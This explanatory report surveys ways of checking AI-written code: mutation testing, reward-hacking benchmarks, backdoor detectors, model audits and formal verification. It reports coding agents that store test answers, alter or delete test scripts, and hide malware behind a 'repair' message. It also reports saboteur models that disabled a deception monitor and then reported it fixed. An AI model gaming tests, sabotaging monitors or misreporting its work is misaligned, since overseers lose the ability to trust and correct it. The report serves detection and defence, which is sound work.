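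The participants approved 74 percent of correct assertions and 51 percent of incorrect ones, so approval by reviewers like them is weak evidence that an assertion is correct. If half of all assertions are correct, about 59 percent of the approved ones are correct.

Participants were no more accurate when a plain-language comment explained the assertion, even if the comment was exactly right. When the comment left out part of what the assertion required, accuracy was 54.3 percent, compared with 62.7 percent with no comment. That difference may be due to chance, but participants were reliably more confident with the incomplete comment.

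The functions were much simpler than most real software, and the assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models probably write fewer wrong assertions, but that doesn't make the remaining ones easier to spot. Taking more time might help, since participants who correctly rejected a wrong assertion spent an average of 123 seconds on it, while those who accepted one spent 97. In follow-up sessions with ten other programmers, those who decided an assertion was wrong had usually worked through a counterexample.

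### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures how well a program's tests catch faults. A tool makes small faults in the program, one at a time, and runs the tests after each. A fault counts as caught if at least one test fails. The mutation score is the share of faults that the tests catch.

Suppose that a shop's program gives free shipping on orders of $50 or more, and that it has two tests, one for an order of $80 and one for an order of $20. A tool tries four faults:

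| Version of the rule | $80 order | $20 order | $50 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: $50 or more | free | charged | free |
| More than $50 | free | charged | charged |
| $51 or more | free | charged | charged |
| Less than $50 | charged | free | charged |
| Always free | free | free | free |

The two tests catch the last two faults, because at least one result differs from the original. They miss the first two, so the score is 2 out of 4, or 50 percent. A third test, for an order of exactly $50, catches both missed faults and raises the score to 100 percent.

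Mutation testing, which plants faults in code to see whether the tests catch them, exposes hollow tests well, since a test that asserts nothing will catch a fault only if the program crashes. Counting assertions is a poor substitute. *Testing with AI Agents* (2026) found that agents' tests had a higher density of assertions than human-written tests, but did not determine whether they caught more faults. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) considers mutation testing especially important when the same agent writes the code, writes the tests and judges the tests. It also warns that mutation testing is likely to be the bottleneck in testing, and that faults planted at the same time in one copy of the code can interfere with each other.

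The best comparison with human programmers slightly favors the models. Leith (2026), in *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored*, studied a tool that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had built over several weeks of ordinary development. Claude's tests caught 399 of 679 planted faults, compared with 396 of 679 for the mostly human-written tests of a similar-sized part of Django.

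Some planted faults make no difference to anything a test could reasonably check, so a score of 59 percent does not mean that the tests would miss 41 percent of real bugs. Leith also undid the code change that had come with each test and ran the test again. Of Claude's tests, 96.6 percent failed, as they should, yet tests from the same set caught only 53.2 percent of the faults planted in those changes. Leith concludes that the mutation score has no absolute scale and is useful mainly for comparing similar sets of tests. The tests that still passed after the change was undone mostly had assertions too loose to tell the old behavior from the new.

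Results are worse when agents write tests from a specification for a program they didn't build. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), one model's tests caught 25.5 percent of planted faults. When the researchers replaced their detailed specification with the developers' own documentation, which was often brief, the same model wrote 40 percent fewer tests and caught only 4.0 percent of the faults. This drop shows how much a test writer depends on a clear specification. The scores aren't comparable with Leith's because the faults were different.

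A perfect mutation score doesn't show that the program is right. If the shop had wanted free shipping only from $60, the three tests would still catch all four faults, and the test at $50 would enforce the wrong rule. Mutation testing measures whether tests fail when the present code is changed, so it can't distinguish a correct expected value from one copied from faulty code. Unstable tests can also distort the score, since a test that fails by chance is counted as catching a fault. Jhanglani and colleagues found that agents' tests were more likely than human-written ones to be unstable, for instance because they used random numbers without fixing them in advance.

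### Accidental and deliberate mismatches

None of these tools has been tested against an author who was trying to evade it. Zhong and colleagues used old comments that programmers had replaced when they changed the code, and Kiecker and colleagues used mistakes that developers later corrected. Lee and colleagues planted small mechanical faults. Zhang and colleagues came closest, because they had Claude Sonnet 4 write deliberately false but plausible messages, but they did not instruct it to fool a checker.

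A test that covers the right case will expose a false description whether its author was careless or malicious. For example, if a function is documented as sorting any list but doesn't, a test with an unsorted list will fail. But a malicious author could deliberately keep to vague claims, false reasons and omissions, which the tools detect less well or which researchers have hardly tested. In July, the Mythos 5 agent described its change as a repair and did not mention the malware. Only 176 of the false messages in Zhang and colleagues' data leave out a significant change in this way, and the six models caught between 26 and 85 percent of them.

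Zhang and colleagues also cite a real attack from 2018, in which someone added a dependency to event-stream, a widely used JavaScript package, with a message describing a routine update. The dependency contained a backdoor for stealing the keys to Bitcoin wallets, and nobody noticed for months. A checker that compared the message with the diff might have flagged the dependency, but the diff would not have shown that it was harmful, because the backdoor was in the other package.

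The recall figures so far apply only to accidental mismatches and artificial faults, and recall on deliberate mismatches could be much lower. To measure that, researchers would have to let people or models write mismatches meant to evade a specific tool and count how many it misses, much as the Underhanded C Contest did with human judges.

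## How well harmful or test-gaming code is detected

Code that games its tests may fail to do its job even if its comment is accurate, and code with a hidden harmful function may still do its job perfectly. To detect either, a checker needs independent knowledge of what the program should do or should never do.

### Three checks for test-gaming

EvilGenie, a benchmark that Gabor and colleagues published in November 2025 and revised in May 2026, compares three automatic checks for test-gaming with human review. The researchers gave coding agents 154 hard problems from programming contests. Each agent worked in a folder containing the problem, its own solution, the visible tests and the script that ran them, and it could edit all of these, which made cheating easy. The researchers held back 30 percent of each problem's tests, up to ten.

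The held-out tests flag a program that passes every visible test but fails at least one hidden one. A file check flags any change to the visible tests or the script. An LLM judge reads the problem and the finished program and classifies it as reward hacking, an honest attempt, or a "heuristic", meaning a shortcut that works in many cases but doesn't solve the whole problem. A person then reviewed the programs these checks flagged.

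Nine of the problems were ambiguous, because their tests rejected some correct answers or contained mistakes. On the other 145, the agents' programs divided as follows, in percent:

| Result | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 77.2 | 42.1 | 58.6 |
| Honest but incorrect | 21.4 | 35.2 | 37.2 |
| Stored the test answers | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0 |
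| Altered the tests | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Heuristic | 0.7 | 20.7 | 0 |
| Deleted the test script | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |

Gabor and colleagues count only stored answers and altered tests as reward hacking. They found one such program by Codex, three by Claude Code and one by Gemini CLI. On the nine ambiguous problems, Codex stored answers four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice. Some of those problems were almost impossible to pass honestly.

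The revision also compared ten models in a shared setup, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found no clear trend in hacking over time. Later releases of Anthropic's reasoning models hacked less, but the researchers can't rule out that the hacking has moved to harder problems. Rates also depend heavily on the task. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and its two LLM judges classified between 20.8 and 76.1 percent of runs as reward hacking, depending on the agent.

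### Why the judge did better than held-out tests

On the 145 unambiguous problems, EvilGenie's held-out tests flagged nine programs. Two had stored answers and three were heuristics. The other four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case, and each failed only one held-out test.

The held-out tests also missed three of the five hacks. Two of Claude Code's programs stored only some of the answers and failed even the visible tests, so they never looked like successes. Gemini CLI altered the test script, but its program was correct and passed both sets of tests. Three of Claude Code's heuristics also passed both sets, because the tests covered too few kinds of input. The researchers picked the hidden tests at random from each problem's original set, so they were probably much like the visible ones. SpecBench's hidden tests combined features, so they could reveal more.

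The file check caught the altered script, but it also flagged Gemini CLI for deleting the script on five problems. Each time, the program had already passed, and Gabor and colleagues think the agent was tidying up. A change to the test files is therefore not enough to show that the agent cheated.

On the unambiguous problems, GPT-5 made one mistake as a judge, mistaking an honest program with an adjustable setting for a heuristic. GPT-4.1 and a version of Claude Sonnet 3.5 made none. The task was fairly easy because a contest solution is one short file, and a list of stored answers is easy to spot when the judge also has the problem statement. Gabor and colleagues expect judges to find large projects harder, and note that another benchmark found this.

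The good results are also based on very few hacks. The judges' scores come from 308 programs by Codex and Claude Code, of which 12 were hacks. Judging by the rates in the table, only four of the hacks were on unambiguous problems. A hack that every check missed would probably not be counted as an error, because people looked at only a small sample of the unflagged programs.

On the ambiguous problems, GPT-5 misjudged four of the 18 programs, though most of these mistakes are debatable. In one case, a program calculated the right number and then looked up how many decimal places the test required. GPT-5 classified this as a hack, but the researchers did not. Reward hacking is hard to measure partly because the term has no precise definition, as *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) points out.

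Judges do much worse on long records of work. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested six models as judges on 517 conversations between a user and a coding agent, about half of which contained a reward hack. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the conversations and software engineers checked them. The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45 percent when it saw one conversation at a time and 63 percent when it could compare several.

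These are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, so GPT-5.2's 63 percent is not necessarily the share of hacks it caught. A coin toss would score about 50 percent on conversations split this evenly. A model with a low score can still be reliable when it flags a hack. When Claude Opus 4.5 judged single conversations, every one it flagged contained a hack, but it missed many other hacks.

The judges recognized altered tests fairly well. They had more trouble with hacks that depend on context, such as using leaked information. They also tended to excuse a hack if the user had accepted the result or the agent had been open about what it did. All six models date from January 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

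Even perfect detection of test-gaming would not show that a program works. In EvilGenie, more than a third of Claude Code's programs were honest attempts that gave wrong answers.

### Harm that leaves the requirements intact

Test-gaming leaves a job undone, so a thorough enough check of the job will reveal it. Deliberate harm is harder to detect because a program can meet every stated requirement and also do something harmful. Attackers once put a tampered version of vsFTPd, a file transfer program, on its official download site. Anyone who logged in with a certain username got full control of the computer. A tester checking that the program transferred files would have no reason to try that username.

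Mutation testing doesn't help here, because it measures whether tests fail when the behavior they are supposed to check is broken. The tampered program broke a rule that nobody would think to write down. Careless programmers also break unwritten rules, and Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes such mistakes as harder than usual to discover, because they rarely cause the failures that automated tools look for.

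Human reviewers can notice violations of unwritten rules, but only if they are looking. In July 2026, the maintainer of myNetwork rejected the Mythos 5 agent's change after a student happened to find the malware and warned about it.

*Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) presents Lily, a tool that looks for backdoors by comparing a program's new version with its old one. Lily runs the new version on automatically generated inputs for ten minutes and records the kinds of requests the program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file. It raises an alarm if an input leads to a combination of requests that is unusual for the new version and that the old version did not make on the same input. It therefore doesn't need a list of forbidden behaviors.

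The researchers tried Lily on 13 commits with backdoors and 432 without. On average, it detected 90 percent of the backdoors and raised false alarms on 0.2 percent of the safe commits. They also tried it on 50 releases with backdoors and 50 without. A release is a published version of the software and can bundle many changes. Lily detected 83 percent of the backdoors in the releases and raised false alarms on 4.3 percent of the safe ones. Its reports pointed maintainers to fewer than a dozen lines of code, even in releases that changed millions of lines.

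The backdoors came from a collection of real and artificial examples, and 13 is a small sample for estimating a detection rate for commits. Lily also can't find a backdoor that was already in the old version. Because it looks for unusual requests, it doesn't check whether the program's results are right.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose that one change in 1,000 is harmful, and that a checker catches 90 percent of harmful changes and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones. These numbers are only illustrative. Out of 100,000 changes, 100 are harmful, and the checker catches 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The share of alarms that are right is

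90 ÷ (90 + 4,995) = 0.018

or under 2 percent. Someone who heard that the checker was "90 percent accurate" would probably expect something very different.

The 5 percent is in line with how researchers set up LLM judges of reward hacking. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) has its judges score each run from 0 to 10 and sets the alarm threshold so that 5 percent of honest runs exceed it. Gabor and colleagues report that the false-alarm rate was 4.6 percent in separate tests by METR.

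Catching more of the harmful changes would hardly increase the share of alarms that are correct. Even if a checker caught all 100, under 2 percent of its alarms would be correct, because harmless changes cause nearly all of them. Reducing false alarms helps much more. With the rates that Lily achieved on commits, about 31 percent of alarms would be correct. But backdoors are probably much rarer than one commit in 1,000. If one in 100,000 had a backdoor, fewer than one alarm in 200 would be correct, even at Lily's rates.

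A checker with many false alarms can still be useful. In the example, it reduces the changes that need a closer look from 100,000 to 5,085, and only about one in 9,500 of the changes it doesn't flag is harmful. Whether this helps depends on the reviewers, who have to read more than 50 harmless changes for every harmful one and may stop reading carefully.

### Auditing the model instead of its code

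A company that suspects sabotage can also examine the model that writes the code. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) reports a trial of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. The researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. Two other versions had no such training.

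An automated auditor tested the five models in about 700 scenarios and produced about 2,100 records. A researcher who did not know which models were saboteurs then had two hours to judge them. He classified all five correctly, rating each saboteur more than 97 percent likely to be one and each benign model less than 50 percent likely.

Some of the evidence was blatant. In one scenario, a saboteur had to fix repeated crashes in a program that monitors AI models for deception. The saboteur removed the program's ability to detect deception and reported that the program was fixed.

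On its own, the automated auditor would have caught only one of the three sabotaging models. It nearly always identified the sabotage in its notes on individual records, but left it out of its overall reports on the other two models. Average scores didn't reveal the sabotage either, because even the benign models behaved erratically more often than Anthropic's released models do. The researcher found the evidence by reading the records with the highest scores for worrying behavior.

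None of the saboteurs were trained to hide sabotage from an audit, so the trial shows only that the audit can catch a model that sabotages openly. Treutlein and colleagues expect that a model whose sabotage always looks like honest mistakes would be much harder to catch. An auditor would then have to compare the model's average performance across many tasks, which their automated auditors have not done well. A model might also behave well because it recognizes the audit.

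Finding clear sabotage is therefore much stronger evidence than finding none. An audit also can't show that any particular piece of code is correct, since code written without harmful intent can still contain mistakes.

### Formal verification

Tests cover only some inputs and audits only some situations, but a proof can cover every input. For example, a function that returns 0 for negative numbers and returns all other numbers unchanged can be proved never to return a negative number. The proof has two cases. If the input is negative, the result is 0. Otherwise, the result is the input itself, which is not negative. These two cases cover every number, including those no tester would try.

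Proofs about real programs have far too many cases for people to check by hand. In formal verification, someone states the property to be proved in a precise logical language, and a fairly small program called a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this work suits language models well, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker does this whether the model was careless or malicious, so nobody needs to know which it was.

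### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, may seem to rule out such guarantees. According to the theorem, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

The proof shows that such a procedure could also be used to determine whether any program eventually stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Suppose a perfect checker could decide whether any program sorts lists correctly. Take any program P and write a new program that runs P, ignores its result, and then sorts the list it was given. The new program sorts lists only if P stops, since otherwise it never gets to the sorting. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether P stops.

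Rice's theorem means that nobody can build a perfect detector of harmful code that works on all programs. It doesn't rule out a proof about a particular program, such as the two-case proof above, or a checker that sometimes returns "don't know". A project could refuse any change that came without a proof. It would then reject some sound code, but it would not have to decide whether every possible program is sound.

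### Proofs for 123 libraries

Formal verification used to take experts years, so it was practical for few projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (code that other programs use). The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

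The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library automatically generated inputs and check for crashes. The project turned each of 239 fuzz tests into a claim that the program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq checked them. The proofs are about the compiled program, so they don't depend on the compiler having translated the code correctly.

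Claude found and patched bugs during formal verification. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports hundreds of errors that fuzz tests had missed, including a flaw in the library libexpat that let certain inputs overflow the memory set aside for them. Where Claude had to change the code, the proof applies to the changed version. Claude could not prove the claim for some test programs.

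The guarantees depend on a simplified model of the computer. The programs do one thing at a time, have a fixed amount of memory, and run under Linux on RISC-V, a type of processor. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers the whole run of a program on x86, a processor type that is much more widely used than RISC-V and harder to model.

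The narrowness of the property probably matters more than the 64-megabyte limit. A library could satisfy the property and still return wrong answers or contain a backdoor, as long as neither caused any of the listed failures. Stronger properties can be proved. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux code for zlib, a common compression format, follows the format's published standard.

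### Reviewing the specification

In *The proof is in the spec*, a post for the company Runtime Verification, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck is now specification and modeling, which determine what is proved. They agree that having a model formalize code is a very effective way to find bugs, but say it doesn't yet establish whether the code is correct.

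Gabor and colleagues describe an early example of a bad specification. GenProg, a program that evolved code by trial and error, had to produce code that sorts a list. The test checked only that the output was in order, so GenProg produced code that returned an empty list, which always counts as in order. A proof that this code's output is always in order would be valid but worthless, because it wouldn't show that the code sorts the list it is given.

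The specification also has to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. With both requirements, nobody could prove that the sorting function with three stored answers is correct, because it fails on the list 9, 7, 8.

Even that specification covers only what the function returns, so a function that sends the list to a stranger could still satisfy it. A team could also require a proof that the function never uses the network, but only if someone thinks to add that requirement.

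The phrase "formally verified" can mislead in the same way as "All tests pass" in a pull request. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technique but warns that people mean very different things by the phrase. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, discusses a system whose developers had announced a project to verify all its core components. By Gunton's account, the work established strong security properties for certain parts of the system.

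Specifications are much shorter than proofs, so people can read them. OpenNET reports about 180 million lines of proofs for the 123 libraries. But reading a specification may not be enough to find its errors. An assertion in a test is a small specification, and the programmers in the July 2026 experiment recognized only about half of the incorrect assertions.

As with tests, the risk is greater if the agent that wrote the code also writes the specification, and a saboteur could leave out whatever it wants to hide. Anthropic's project reduced this risk by starting from existing fuzz tests instead of asking Claude to decide what each library should guarantee.
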